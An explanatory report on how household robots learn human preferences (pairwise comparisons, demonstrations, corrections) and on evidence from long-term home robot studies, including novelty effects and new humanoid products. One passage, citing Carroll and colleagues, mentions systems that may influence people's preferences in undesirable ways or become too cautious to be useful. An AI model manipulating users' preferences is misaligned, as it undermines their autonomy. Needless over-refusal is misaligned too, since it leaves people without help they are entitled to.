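# What robots in people's homes show about learning human preferences

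## How does a robot learn what people want?

Preference-based reward learning is a group of methods for teaching a robot how a person wants it to behave. The person may choose between behaviours, correct a movement, demonstrate a task or say what went wrong. The robot's software uses this evidence to estimate a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or behaviour a number. The robot then tries to make that number as high as possible.

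Household robots are an obvious use for such methods. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) points out that the designer of a household robot may not know how its owner would like it to treat their possessions. But researchers have developed most of the methods in short laboratory sessions with one person at a time. A robot in a home may stay for years, often among several people, with no researcher present.

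### Reward functions

Engineers call the path a robot takes through a task, from first movement to last, a trajectory. A reward function, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) defined it in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, maps each trajectory to a single number. A common way to build one is to list features, meaning measurable aspects of the task, and give each feature a weight:

r(A) = w₁ × feature₁(A) + w₂ × feature₂(A) + …

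In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) used this form for a simulated arm that carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered surface. Four features mattered: the distance to a laptop, the height above the table, the distance to a person and how upright the cup stayed. The scene also contained an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, whose correct weights were all zero. Someone who worries about the laptop would put a large weight on the distance to it, while someone who dislikes machinery near their face would care more about the distance to the person. To learn the reward function, the robot estimates these weights.

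Other systems do without the list and use a neural network to score what the robot's cameras record. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* for a robot that folds shorts and sets a table. Even setting a table involves preferences about where the cutlery goes, how carefully the robot handles fragile plates, how fast it works, and whether it makes people nearby uncomfortable, for example by pointing a knife at them.

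### Pairwise comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two robot behaviours and says which they prefer. The format is popular partly because people often find it easier to rank behaviours than to demonstrate an ideal one, as *Residual Reward Models* (2025) notes. To turn the answers into rewards, researchers typically use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person picks behaviour A over behaviour B:

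P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) shows that only the difference between the two rewards matters. If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half. A difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 about 0.95. Under this model, people's choices are therefore often inconsistent when two options are close and rarely inconsistent when one is far better.

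Suppose a person compares the same two behaviours ten times and picks A eight times. The odds are then 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. Under the model, the odds equal exp(r(A) − r(B)), so the reward difference is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the only difference is that A passes 10 centimetres farther from the laptop, each extra centimetre adds about 0.14 to the reward. Ten answers give only a rough estimate. A 95% confidence interval for the probability that the person picks A runs from about 0.49 to 0.94, which corresponds to a reward difference between roughly zero and 2.8.

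The accuracy of the estimate also depends on the reason for the two answers for B. The person may have a mild but steady preference for A and have chosen B twice by mistake. They may prefer A on most days and B when guests come. Or two members of the household may have taken turns answering. The model returns 1.39 in every case, because it treats any answer other than the favourite as noise.

People don't want to answer the same question repeatedly, so in practice a robot asks about many different pairs and pools the answers through the shared weights. Merker and colleagues have the robot pick the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. They refine this by checking which features the person's earlier teaching covered badly and concentrating the questions on those features. In simulation, this refinement beat the standard approach by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only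 a few questions. In a user study, the robot also recovered people's rewards more accurately when it told them which features to pay attention to.

Torne and colleagues object to the usual question of which of two behaviours is better overall, because it is hard to answer when one is faster and the other is safer. They instead let people name their own scales, such as speed or carefulness, and compare the behaviours on each. Across four real and two simulated tasks, this improved performance by 38 percentage points over methods that rely on success labels or a single overall preference.

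### Demonstrations, corrections, speech and observation

To give a demonstration, a person performs the task or guides the robot through it. The robot then looks for a reward function that scores the demonstration above the alternatives. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. But many reward functions can fit the same demonstration (*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, 2026). People also cannot attend to everything at once. Merker and colleagues describe someone who teaches a robot to carry a knife across a kitchen and steers well clear of the hot stove, but does not consistently keep the knife away from every person. Software that assumes the teaching was complete would give too little weight to people's safety.

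Physical corrections are quicker. The person moves the robot's arm by hand in the middle of a task, and the robot treats the new path as better than the one it had planned. But it is harder to tell why the person made the correction. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) give the example of a person who drags an arm away from a laptop. The same drag also moves the arm away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the person could have wanted any of these effects.

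A robot can also learn from when a person corrects it. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) converted each of 876 corrections from 120 people into pairwise comparisons. Some ranked the corrected path above the planned one. Others ranked moments in the robot's movement before the correction, on the assumption that its behaviour looks increasingly bad to the person until they intervene. The path comparisons were particularly good for inferring the person's goal, and the comparisons between moments were good for predicting corrections.

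Speech and writing have the advantage that people can name what matters. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, a language model uses remarks like "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" to edit the robot's list of features. It adds the laptop, broadens the entry to cover all electronics and removes a bowl that is irrelevant to the task. The method uses the remark only to identify which features matter. It then uses demonstrations to set how much weight each one gets.

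A robot can also learn from people who are not trying to teach it anything. *EgoAsk* (2026) surveys household systems that infer preferences from where people keep their belongings and how objects move during the daily routine. One prompt in *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) gives a language model records of object movements from two days. On one day, a mug goes from the cupboard to the coffee maker at 8:20 and reaches the sink by 8:50. The model has to predict what the person will need next, so that the robot can put it in place. *PARAssist* (2026) describes a robot that watched a person do their part of a shared task, such as making pizza, and inferred the order of steps they preferred and how many items they liked to have in the shared space.

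In 2020 Jeon and colleagues showed that a single formula can cover nearly all of these sources. They treat each piece of behaviour as a choice from a set of options, where the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its reward. A pairwise comparison has two options, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have shown. Someone who switches the robot off has chosen to stop it rather than let it carry on, so the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do had a low reward. Shoes in a neat row by the door are also evidence, since somebody put effort into arranging them. A coefficient called beta sets how reliably people pick the best option. At zero they choose at random, and as beta rises they get closer to always picking the best one.

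Researchers still use this scheme, for instance in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026). Jeon and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in it. Unless the person sees an explicit list of options, the designer has to guess what the options were, and a wrong guess can lead to the wrong reward. For example, if someone switches off a robot because a baby has just fallen asleep, the robot might wrongly learn that the person disliked its route.

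### A typical study from 2026

In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) tested ways of asking people with paralysis how an assistive robot should behave. They recruited ten adults with conditions such as spinal cord injury, stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. The preferences were how fast the robot should move, how often it should notify the user and how much distance it should keep. The robot, a Stretch 3 with a wheeled base and an arm, fetched objects for a meal in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen set up for the study.

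Participants gave their preferences after watching pre-recorded videos of the robot, shot from first-person and overhead views. The robot navigated and communicated autonomously, but a hidden operator controlled how it handled objects, which researchers call a Wizard of Oz setup. The team justifies using videos by citing earlier research in which people gave similar feedback on filmed and physically present robots when the task was simple. That may well be true of first impressions, but the research doesn't show how people would judge the robot after living with it for a month.

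Each participant tried three ways of answering. A questionnaire took 4 minutes and 10 seconds on average, and open-ended comments in speech or text took 6 minutes and 16 seconds. The third method had 153 pairwise comparisons, and the researchers stopped each participant after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. By then people had completed about 41. At that pace the whole set would have taken nearly two hours. Participants also rated the comparisons as far more work than the comments. The study used the full set of comparisons instead of selecting the most informative ones. The researchers argue that even a selective version would be too demanding for these users, but they did not test one.

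Language models then turned the comments into decision trees, with rules such as keeping a larger distance when the robot approaches the user's side. The study is unusual in producing fixed rules rather than a reward function, but its short session, small menu of behaviours and single respondent are common in the field. Three occupational therapists judged the rules safe and faithful to what participants had said, and participants mostly approved of their own rules. The therapists noted that the system would not adapt by itself, for example by sending fewer notifications as the user became more comfortable. The paper lists the lack of learning over long-term use as a limitation and leaves trials of the rules on a physical robot during daily activities to future work.

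### Four assumptions

A robot that learns from one session and is then placed in someone's home depends on four assumptions: early answers are representative of later ones, the reward stays fixed, there is only one person to learn from, and people's behaviour reflects a reward the robot can represent.

Some evidence from outside the home suggests that robots should not rely on people's early answers. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) had six blind people use a suitcase-shaped guide robot in a museum, in three sessions over three weeks. One button produced a description of the surroundings, and another made the robot ask people to move. At first participants pressed buttons out of curiosity. Later they asked for descriptions when they needed particular information, and they increasingly let the robot speak for them in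 noisy or crowded places while handling quieter situations themselves. A study of six people in a museum cannot show how common such shifts are in homes, but a robot that stopped learning after the first session would have learned mostly from people experimenting with it. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) found that software infers preferences less well when it treats a person's behaviour as stable while they are still finding out what they like. Modelling the person as a learner fixed most of the problem, even when the details of the model were wrong.

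The assumption of a fixed reward can fail even if the person's early answers were accurate when they gave them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) criticises existing methods for modelling people with a single, static reward function. In one of its examples, Alice tells an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to ignore that and order fast food. It is not obvious which instruction the assistant should follow. The paper compares eight possible answers, and each either risks encouraging the system to influence people in undesirable ways or makes it too cautious to be of much use. Some newer work models preference drift, a lasting change in what a person wants, from the start. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), an agent keeps a memory of the user's preferences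 and revises it when, for example, their favourite drink changes.

Most personalisation research also considers only a single user, according to Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*. Their example is an assistive robot working with a caregiver and a care recipient who want different things during a frailty assessment. The prompt in *Robots That Take Initiative* states that the robot lives with one person. Collecting data from more people does not necessarily help. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* that even studies with feedback from several users typically combine it to train a single policy, meaning one way of behaving for everybody. They instead group users with similar tastes and train a policy for each group, which they tested on simulated walking and running. That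 could suit a company with many customers, but it does not address what one robot should do when two people in the same kitchen disagree.

The last assumption is that the robot can represent the reward the person has in mind. When no reward function available to the robot matches what the person cares about, the problem is called misspecification. Bobu and colleagues used the example of a person who wants a robot to carry cups close to the table, when the robot has no feature for distance to the table. The person pushes the arm down, and ordinary software attributes the push to some feature it does have. Bobu and colleagues instead estimate beta along with the weights, so that a push that no available reward explains well lowers the robot's confidence in its interpretation. They concede that this can fail with a larger set of possible rewards, because the robot can often find one that explains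 a single push fairly well and will then mistake the missing feature for a little noise. Only a lot more input from the person would expose the error. But a short list of features is more likely to leave out something the household cares about.

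## What studies of robots in homes exist, and how far can they be trusted?

Testing these four assumptions requires evidence from people who have lived with a robot. *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 studies that provide some. Social robots interact with people by talking or by behaving like a pet. In these studies, researchers placed them in real homes, where they offered company, gave reminders or coached people on their health.

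### The 2026 review

The team searched seven databases in June 2023 and July 2024. Two reviewers screened 4,244 articles by title and abstract, then assessed the full text of 155. The review includes only peer-reviewed journal articles in English, so it leaves out conference papers. Technical problems also prevented the team from searching the libraries of the ACM and the IEEE, two professional bodies that publish much of the research on robots. The review does not cover robot vacuum cleaners, so it is a better guide to care robots than to household robots in general.

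The studies had between 1 and 220 participants, and most had fewer than 20. In 37 of the 39 studies, the main participants were aged 50 or over. Almost all the research took place in high-income countries, mainly in Europe and East Asia. Samples of fewer than 20 people can show that something happens in homes, but not how often. For example, if none of 15 randomly chosen households did something, up to about 18% of all households could still be doing it, at the 95% confidence level.

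The review lists 16 studies with people who lived alone and only eight with people who shared a home, a group that can include people who lived only with a pet. Two studies appear in both groups, and 17 appear in neither. Eight studies also included caregivers, but there is little evidence on what happens when several people live with the same robot.

Deployments lasted from two days to four years. The two-day study used NAO, a small humanoid. The four-year study used Hyodol, a talking doll for older adults, some of whom had lost contact with their families. Only a few studies ran for more than three months. In 32 of the studies, people could use the robot whenever they liked, without supervision. In the other seven, caregivers or researchers encouraged or told people to use it, so how much they used it is weaker evidence of what they wanted.

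Most of the robots looked like people or animals, and two studies used a flowerpot with a face. Only some had arms, so the studies are more useful for learning how people live with a robot than how a robot should do physical tasks, such as carrying a cup of coffee.

The reviewers also checked the quality of each study against five criteria, which depended on the study's design. Thirty studies met at least three. The eight that used only qualitative methods, such as interviews, met all five. The five randomised trials did less well. In four of them, the reviewers could not tell whether the people who assessed the results knew which group each participant was in.

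### What the instruments measure

A reward function has to score every behaviour the robot could choose, including ones nobody in the household has seen. Researchers designed the instruments they use in homes for purposes other than learning such a function.

Ratings summarise a person's opinion of the robot as it is. Kian, Ignatova and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)*, tested a small robot that guides university students with anxiety through therapy exercises. Participants rated it on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The average was 78.89 among 103 participants in the laboratory and 87.5 among four people who had the robot at home for six weeks. The home average is encouraging, but with only four people, one person's score can change it considerably. Neither average shows whether the robot should speak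 more slowly or wait longer for an answer.

Usage logs record when the robot ran and for how long, so researchers don't have to rely on residents' memories. But a log records only a choice between using the robot and not using it, and many things can affect that choice. Suppose a household runs its robot vacuum cleaner five days a week in March and two days a week in April. If each day counts as a choice under the Bradley-Terry model, then in March the reward for running the robot was higher than the reward for leaving it off by ln(5/2), or about 0.92. In April it was lower by the same amount. The difference fell by about 1.83, but the log does not show why. The residents may have come to dislike the noise, bought a better broom, or grown tired of clearing toys off the floor before each run.

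In a diary study, people write down what happened and how they felt, ideally soon afterwards. Diaries can supply context that a log lacks, such as that a child was asleep. However, people tend to write about whatever stands out, so they may never mention an arrangement that works well.

Interviews let people explain themselves at length and are probably the best way to discover features that the designer left out. But the explanations people give later may differ from what influenced them at the time. The person who agrees to be interviewed also may not be the one who uses the robot most.

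Card sorting comes closest to a pairwise comparison. Participants sort cards showing words or pictures into groups, or rank them by importance. Someone might put "quiet" above "thorough". But a robot has to choose between particular behaviours, and this ranking doesn't show how much extra noise the person would accept to have more crumbs picked up.

Researchers can learn more by combining these methods. A log might show that a robot stopped running on Sunday afternoons, and an interview might reveal that a grandparent naps then. The designer could add "someone is asleep" to the robot's features. To weight that feature, the robot would still have to learn how much the household values undisturbed sleep compared with a clean floor.

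### Volunteers, politeness and breakdowns

People who agree to live with an experimental robot are unlikely to be typical. Karaosmanoglu and colleagues note that some researchers recruited only older adults who were comfortable with technology, and that several studies did not report how many people failed to respond or why. Researchers also excluded some people before the study began because their homes were too small, had two storeys or contained obstacles such as carpets and cables.

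Research teams normally lend participants the robot for free, so the studies lack one of the most direct signs of how much people value it, which is whether they would pay for it. Cost appeared as a barrier in only four of the 39 studies, but participants who don't pay for the robot have little reason to mention cost. Free lending could also lower or raise use. Someone who has spent thousands of dollars has a reason to persist with a disappointing robot, while a borrower can put it in a cupboard. But a borrower may also keep using it as a courtesy to the lender.

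Courtesy does seem to affect how participants behave. In five of the reviewed studies, people treated the robot differently because they were taking part in research. For example, some felt a sense of obligation, took extra care not to damage the robot, or used it more at the start and end of the study. Politeness can therefore distort usage logs as well as ratings. Software that learned only from use might treat a burst of activity before the researchers' last visit as a sign of renewed enthusiasm.

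Dropouts can create a false trend. Suppose 20 households rate their robots 3 out of 5 on average, and five that rated theirs 1 later withdraw. If the other 15 keep their ratings the same, the average rises to about 3.7. To avoid this mistake, researchers have to compare the same households at the start and end, and report separately on those that left.

Poor performance was a barrier in 23 of the 39 studies. The causes included faulty hardware and software, speech recognition errors, bad connections and trouble moving around the home. A person whose robot mishears three requests for music may stop asking, and the log will then show fewer requests even if the person likes music as much as ever.

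These biases weaken favorable findings more than unfavorable ones. Volunteers who like technology, pay nothing and want to please the researchers have several reasons to keep using a robot and to speak well of it. If many of them stop using it anyway, that is hard to explain by how the sample was chosen. High satisfaction among the same people is much weaker evidence, because the biases could have produced it.

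### Humanoid robots at the end of 2026

Companies are now trying to sell general-purpose robots that can attempt many more household tasks than the robots in the review. Very few households appear to have one so far.

The best-known example is NEO, a humanoid from the US-Norwegian company 1X. 1X's order page lists a refundable $200 deposit and a 2026 start for US deliveries. The full price is $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, according to *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026).

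Reports conflict on whether NEO has reached customers. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* ("Humanoids have finally arrived in people's flats, but with one awkward nuance", 2026) described NEO as already on sale. On 3 November, Koetsier's *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026) still called it "upcoming". Its maker's chief executive had promised that NEO would enter homes by the end of the year. At the time, some employees were using heads from defective robots to control devices at home.

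Much of the confusion probably comes from counting orders as deliveries. Mike Oitzman of *The Robot Report* wrote earlier in the year that the first year's production had sold out within five days, and that the factory was supplying 1X's own research and internal home tests. If that was still the case in early November, 1X had some robots in homes, but its ordinary customers were still waiting for theirs.

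The status of the SeeLight S1, a humanoid on wheels made in Wuhan, is similarly unclear. In June, Shen and Du wrote in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (2026) that the first 100 robots had "entered household testing". But the demonstration they described took place in a model apartment, and they quoted co-founder Zhu Zheng as saying that trials would open to real households in the third quarter (July to September). People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) also describes the free trial in 100 homes as a plan for that quarter. The company's June statements support this planned start, but they cannot show that the trial began on time.

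If it goes ahead as described, the SeeLight trial will be larger than most of the studies in the review. The company says it will choose homes with varied family structures, which could help fill the gap on shared households. It had already received more than 2,000 messages from people who wanted to join, so the participants may be unusually keen. With their consent, it plans to collect data to check the robot's functions, find faults and improve later versions. The company would need to ask further questions to learn whether residents want something different after three months.

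In San Francisco, Tau Robotics sends humanoids to clean homes for $30 an hour. The company made the service public at the end of July, but it was still open only to selected applicants in early December, according to *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026). Two robots usually come for each visit and leave when they have finished. Customers don't have to live with them between visits, so this report doesn't count the service as an in-home deployment. Repeat bookings could still provide useful evidence, since customers pay for each one.

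Other companies are further behind. Tesla now aims to deliver its Optimus humanoid to customers in late 2027 (Lambert, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, October 2026). A UBS Securities analyst expects industrial uses to grow first and calls the home a "more distant market" (quoted in China Daily, *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market*, 2026).

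These services are too new for any long-term study of ordinary customers. Tau's service has been public for about four months. The SeeLight trial could have run for five months at most, and NEO's customers were apparently still waiting for their robots in November. The published accounts of Tau and SeeLight include prices, demonstrations and plans, but no repeated measurements of the same households.

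### How much of the work do people do remotely?

At Tau, a person operates every robot from a central location, with help from AI. Chief executive Alex Koch told ABC News (*San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots*, 2026) that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid. Koch said vacuuming already worked "pretty well" and wiping a kitchen counter was feasible. Ken Goldberg, an engineering professor at UC Berkeley, doubted that such robots could do anything close to a useful job of cleaning a house.

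1X says its NEO robot will have "basic autonomy" for early owners, and that an employee can supervise it remotely at scheduled times for complex tasks it does not know. Mielnik reports that operators will control NEO at first, and Компьютерра describes an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset. These descriptions make it hard to predict how NEO and its operators would divide the work in an ordinary week. The makers of the SeeLight S1, by contrast, say it completes long household tasks independently. Their evidence is a promotional video and a demonstration in a model apartment where the robots had trained for less than a month.

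Remote operation complicates preference learning because residents are reacting partly to the operator's behaviour. Suppose an operator folds towels in thirds because their own family does, and the resident doesn't care enough to object. Software that treats the session as a demonstration may record folding in thirds as the resident's preference. This is a realistic concern for NEO, since 1X says the remote sessions also help the robot learn new abilities.

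Residents may also behave differently when they know a stranger operating the robot can see into their home. They might close the bedroom door or put papers away before a session. If they would leave the door open for a fully autonomous robot, closing it reflects a preference about the operator. Researchers can't distinguish this from a preference about the robot if the log doesn't record who was in control.

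### Do findings from weak robots apply to capable ones?

A company building a humanoid could reasonably object that most of this evidence comes from talking dolls and unreliable prototypes. People who gave up on a robot that couldn't understand them might have kept one that could. The review considerably supports this objection, since poor performance and disappointed expectations were among the barriers it found most often. Robots are also improving. In January, 1X (2026) announced an update that it said lets NEO attempt tasks with objects and in environments that are new to the robot.

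One test of a finding is whether it would still hold if the robot worked perfectly. People who stop giving voice commands after repeated errors might resume if speech recognition improved, but people who do not want a camera in the bathroom would still object to one that worked perfectly. A more capable robot would also still face privacy concerns, which arose in seven of the reviewed studies, and negative opinions from family or others in the user's social circle, which arose in six. Visitors, holidays and busy days would still interrupt its use, as they did in the studies.

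It is less clear how far other findings apply to newer robots. The review describes people losing interest once they knew what a robot could do. A robot with more abilities might take longer to become familiar, so older studies may be a poor guide to how many weeks interest lasts, even if people still lose it eventually. Better robots could also still fall short of expectations, since the owner of a humanoid that can fold shirts may expect it to iron them too. In some of the reviewed studies, people with more technical knowledge expected more from the robot and were disappointed.

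The newest robots still have some of the limitations of older ones. In reports cited by Shen and Du, people who tried robot housekeeping services said that tidying four books could take more than five minutes, folding one garment often took more than ten, and a robot sometimes spilled water when it reached for a mug. Their opinions of the robots will also partly reflect this slowness and spilling.

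Preferences may even be harder to learn for robots that can do more. A robot vacuum cleaner mainly has to learn where and when to clean. The promotional video for the SeeLight S1 shows it making the bed, cooking tomatoes and eggs, cleaning the toilet, folding clothes and feeding the fish. Each of these tasks adds choices that people in the same home may feel strongly about, such as how much salt to put in the eggs or whether the robot may enter a bedroom.

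## How much of what people do in the first weeks is due to novelty?

A novelty effect is a change in use or opinion that occurs because a robot is new and fades as the robot becomes familiar. A newly arrived robot has no information about its household, so it makes sense for it to ask most of its questions in the first weeks. This is a problem for preference learning because people's answers are most likely to depend on the robot being new during those same weeks.

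Studies that followed people at home differ on how opinions of the robot change over time. In one, opinions mostly rose briefly and then fell over six months, while in another they fell first and later recovered.

### Two different time courses

In *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, Fink, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) gave a Roomba to each of nine households around Lausanne, Switzerland, with 30 people in total, half of them children. The researchers visited each home a week before the robot arrived, on the day they delivered it, and about two weeks, two months and six months later. They interviewed each household as a group and had people keep cleaning diaries. One family moved abroad after five months and missed the last visit.

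Participants rated the robot five times on scales from 1 to 7. The averages below come from the 15 participants with usable ratings.

| Rating | Before seeing it | After first use | Two weeks | Two months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Impact on the household | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Intelligence | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Ease of use | 5.6 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
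| Fun | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Overall impression | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

Ratings of usefulness and impact peaked after the first use and ended lower than they began. The researchers' tests put the probability of changes this large arising by chance alone at about 5% for usefulness and 2% for impact. Those percentages are probably too low, because the tests treat the 15 people's ratings as independent, but members of the same family rated the robot in front of each other.

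Ratings of fun hardly changed, although fun is the rating novelty would be expected to inflate most. Ratings of ease of use stayed above their starting point. The clearest fall was in people's belief that the robot would change anything in their home, which looks more like people learning what a Roomba does than excitement wearing off. The interviews do show some excitement fading, though. Most households still described a fascination with the robot after two weeks, but after two months it was "just another cleaning tool".

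Households also diverged in ways that the gentle decline in the table's averages doesn't show. The standard deviation of the usefulness ratings, which measures their spread around the average, rose from 1.0 after the first use to 1.9 at two months and stayed there. By the end, three households had made the robot part of their routine, four used it occasionally and two had stopped. Before seeing the robot, the people who later adopted it had the lowest expectations, at 4.5 for overall impression, and those who later rejected it had the highest, at 5.7. Over the whole study, the adopters averaged 6.2 and the rejecters 3.8. If those averages cover all five ratings, the adopters' other four ratings averaged about 6.6, roughly two points above their initial rating, and the rejecters' averaged about 3.3, more than two points below theirs.

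Fink and colleagues suggest that the robot pleasantly surprised people who expected little and disappointed those who expected a lot. That is plausible, but only two households rejected the robot. The father in one of them had a background in robotics and, according to the researchers, more realistic expectations than the other participants.

*Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2016) reports the opposite time course. The researchers placed 70 robots in people's homes for up to six months and used questionnaires and interviews at six points. Evaluations dropped at first, then rose with longer use. The researchers link the rise to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like a new thing more as it becomes familiar. In an earlier study, *Sharing a life with Harvey* (2015), de Graaf, Allouch and Klamer installed a social robot in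 older people's homes for three ten-day periods. Consistent with this explanation, familiarity raised ratings of the robot's usefulness, intelligence and sociability.

Ratings may also have risen later because unhappy users left. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk placed 70 robots in homes for six months and, in *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, collected people's reasons for refusing or abandoning them. If the people who refused or abandoned the robot also stopped rating it, their departure alone could have raised the average, though it would not explain the initial drop.

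The Swiss researchers kept visiting every household, whether or not it still used the robot. If they had reported only the three households that adopted it, they would probably have published a rising curve too, so the two studies may conflict less than they seem to. The studies also used different machines, and people may need longer to decide whether a social robot is good company than to judge a vacuum cleaner by the crumbs it leaves behind.

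Novelty doesn't always make people too positive. In the 2015 doctoral thesis *Living with robots*, De Graaf found that people at first denied they could form any kind of relationship with a robot, but some said they had after using one at home. Their acceptance of a robot at first depended more on whether they felt able to operate it, and later more on their attitudes to the robot itself. Someone who rejects a chatty robot in the first week may be judging a kind of interaction they have never had before. A robot that took that early answer as final would stop chatting before they could find out whether they might come to enjoy it.

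### Why use declines

A robot is more likely to learn from what people do than from the opinions they give in ratings. *Understanding Factors that Shape Children's Long Term Engagement* (Cagiltay, White and colleagues, 2022) recorded what children did with a reading companion week by week. The children, aged 10 to 12 and with little interest in science, read popular-science books aloud to a small robot called Misty, which commented on the text. Fourteen children completed the four weeks.

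All 14 children used the robot in the first week. The number who did not use it at all rose to one in the second week, two in the third and four in the fourth. Three children read with it at least once a day in the first week, but by the fourth week none did.

Some parents attributed the decline to fading novelty, but the study also took place during the summer, when three families went away for a week and others had visitors or took shorter trips. One girl, called Penny in the study, enjoyed the robot but ran out of books that interested her. A boy, called Allen, disliked reading aloud because it was slower, so he stopped using the robot and kept reading the books by himself. For some children, their parents' reminders turned the reading into a chore. A usage log would show missed sessions in all these cases, but not the reasons for them.

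The sessions also got longer. In the fourth week, nine of the 14 children typically read for at least 15 minutes at a time, compared with six in the first. Many of the children who carried on had settled into fewer, longer sessions, which is hard to describe as a simple loss of interest.

Nearly half of the children came to find the robot's encouraging remarks about their abilities repetitive or "too positive". If the robot had asked the children about these remarks in the first few days, it might have learned to make more of them.

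The Swiss cleaning diaries show that people used the Roomba much more in the first phase than later, but novelty may not explain the whole drop. The share of cleaning activities that involved the ordinary vacuum cleaner, which wasn't new, also fell, from 17% before the robot arrived to 15% at two months and 8% at six months. The robot may have taken over some of that work. Fink and colleagues also suspect that joining a study about cleaning had prompted people to vacuum more at the start. If so, part of the fall in Roomba use came from that effect wearing off rather than from the robot becoming less novel.

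People can also keep using a robot after they have lost interest in it. *Mixed-Method Long-Term Robot Usage* (Ostrowski, Breazeal and Park, 2022) combined usage logs with interviews of older adults who hosted a social robot for one to 12 months. Feelings such as guilt affected whether they used it, as did how the robot moved, whether it started interactions itself and how well it met their expectations. In the children's study, a boy called Murphy read with Misty about once a week, mostly on the days when a researcher interviewed him. He told the researchers that the robot's comments made no impression on him. Software that treated each session as evidence that he liked the robot would have overestimated his interest.

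The older adults gave their interviews a month into living with the robot, so the interviews are better evidence about the early weeks than about why somebody was still using the robot in the tenth month.

### After the first few months

Fink and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from Sung, whose team had studied Roombas in 30 US households. Sung suggested that novelty effects are strong in the first two weeks and that use after about two months is largely free of them. Fink and colleagues say their own results confirm this. Their interviews mostly support it, but their ratings do so less clearly. Between two and six months, ratings of usefulness fell by another 0.3 points, perceived impact by 0.4 and perceived intelligence by 0.5. With 15 people, changes that small could be due to chance, but they give little reason to think that opinions had settled. Four of the nine households still hadn't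 clearly decided about the robot after six months.

Nagata, Satake and colleagues (2026) took measurements over a much longer period in *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot*. They followed five women in Japan, aged 85 to 90 and living alone, who had mild cognitive impairment or had developed psychosis late in life. The robot, RoBoHoN, is a talking humanoid about 20 centimetres tall. The women had already tried it for two to five months and then spent two months without it, so it was no longer entirely new to them when the 18 months began.

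Their average score on the System Usability Scale was 75.5 out of 100 at four months, 82 at eight, 78.5 at 13 and 81 at 18. Four of the five wanted to keep the robot. The fifth said its conversation was too repetitive, and her score had dropped from 90 at eight months to 72.5 at the end. With only five people, one person's change in the opposite direction is more informative than the average.

Loneliness is harder to interpret. On a scale from 20 to 80, the average loneliness score fell from 43.2 before the robot was installed to 36.0 at four months, and was still 37.4 at 18 months. Four women had improved by the fourth month, and although all four later lost some of the improvement, none returned to her starting score. Nagata and colleagues write that the improvement did not last, which they consider consistent with a novelty effect, but their published scores suggest that it only partly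 faded. The robot may not have been responsible for the improvement, because there was no comparison group and one of the women who improved also began to see more of her family and spend more time at a day centre.

The researchers also lost the usage logs in January 2022, about eight months in, when they replaced their customised robots with the commercial version, so evidence about daily use after that depends on what the women and their families said. The replacement revealed a preference that could hardly have appeared in the first week. The new robot looked identical, but its count of days since it was first switched on had restarted. One woman found this confusing, apparently because it broke the continuity with the robot she had been living with.

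Several of the same researchers had run an earlier trial with the same robot model and complete logs. In *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline*, Figueroa, Yamazaki and colleagues (2023) found that participants were still using the robot after several weeks. The trial lasted between seven and 20 weeks, depending on the person. But the robot performed random actions during the day to catch people's attention, so some of the continued use may have been people responding when it repeatedly started conversations.

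Other benefits have faded more quickly. Nagata and colleagues cite a study of the talking doll Hyodol in which depressive symptoms had fallen after three months, but the improvement was no longer evident after six.

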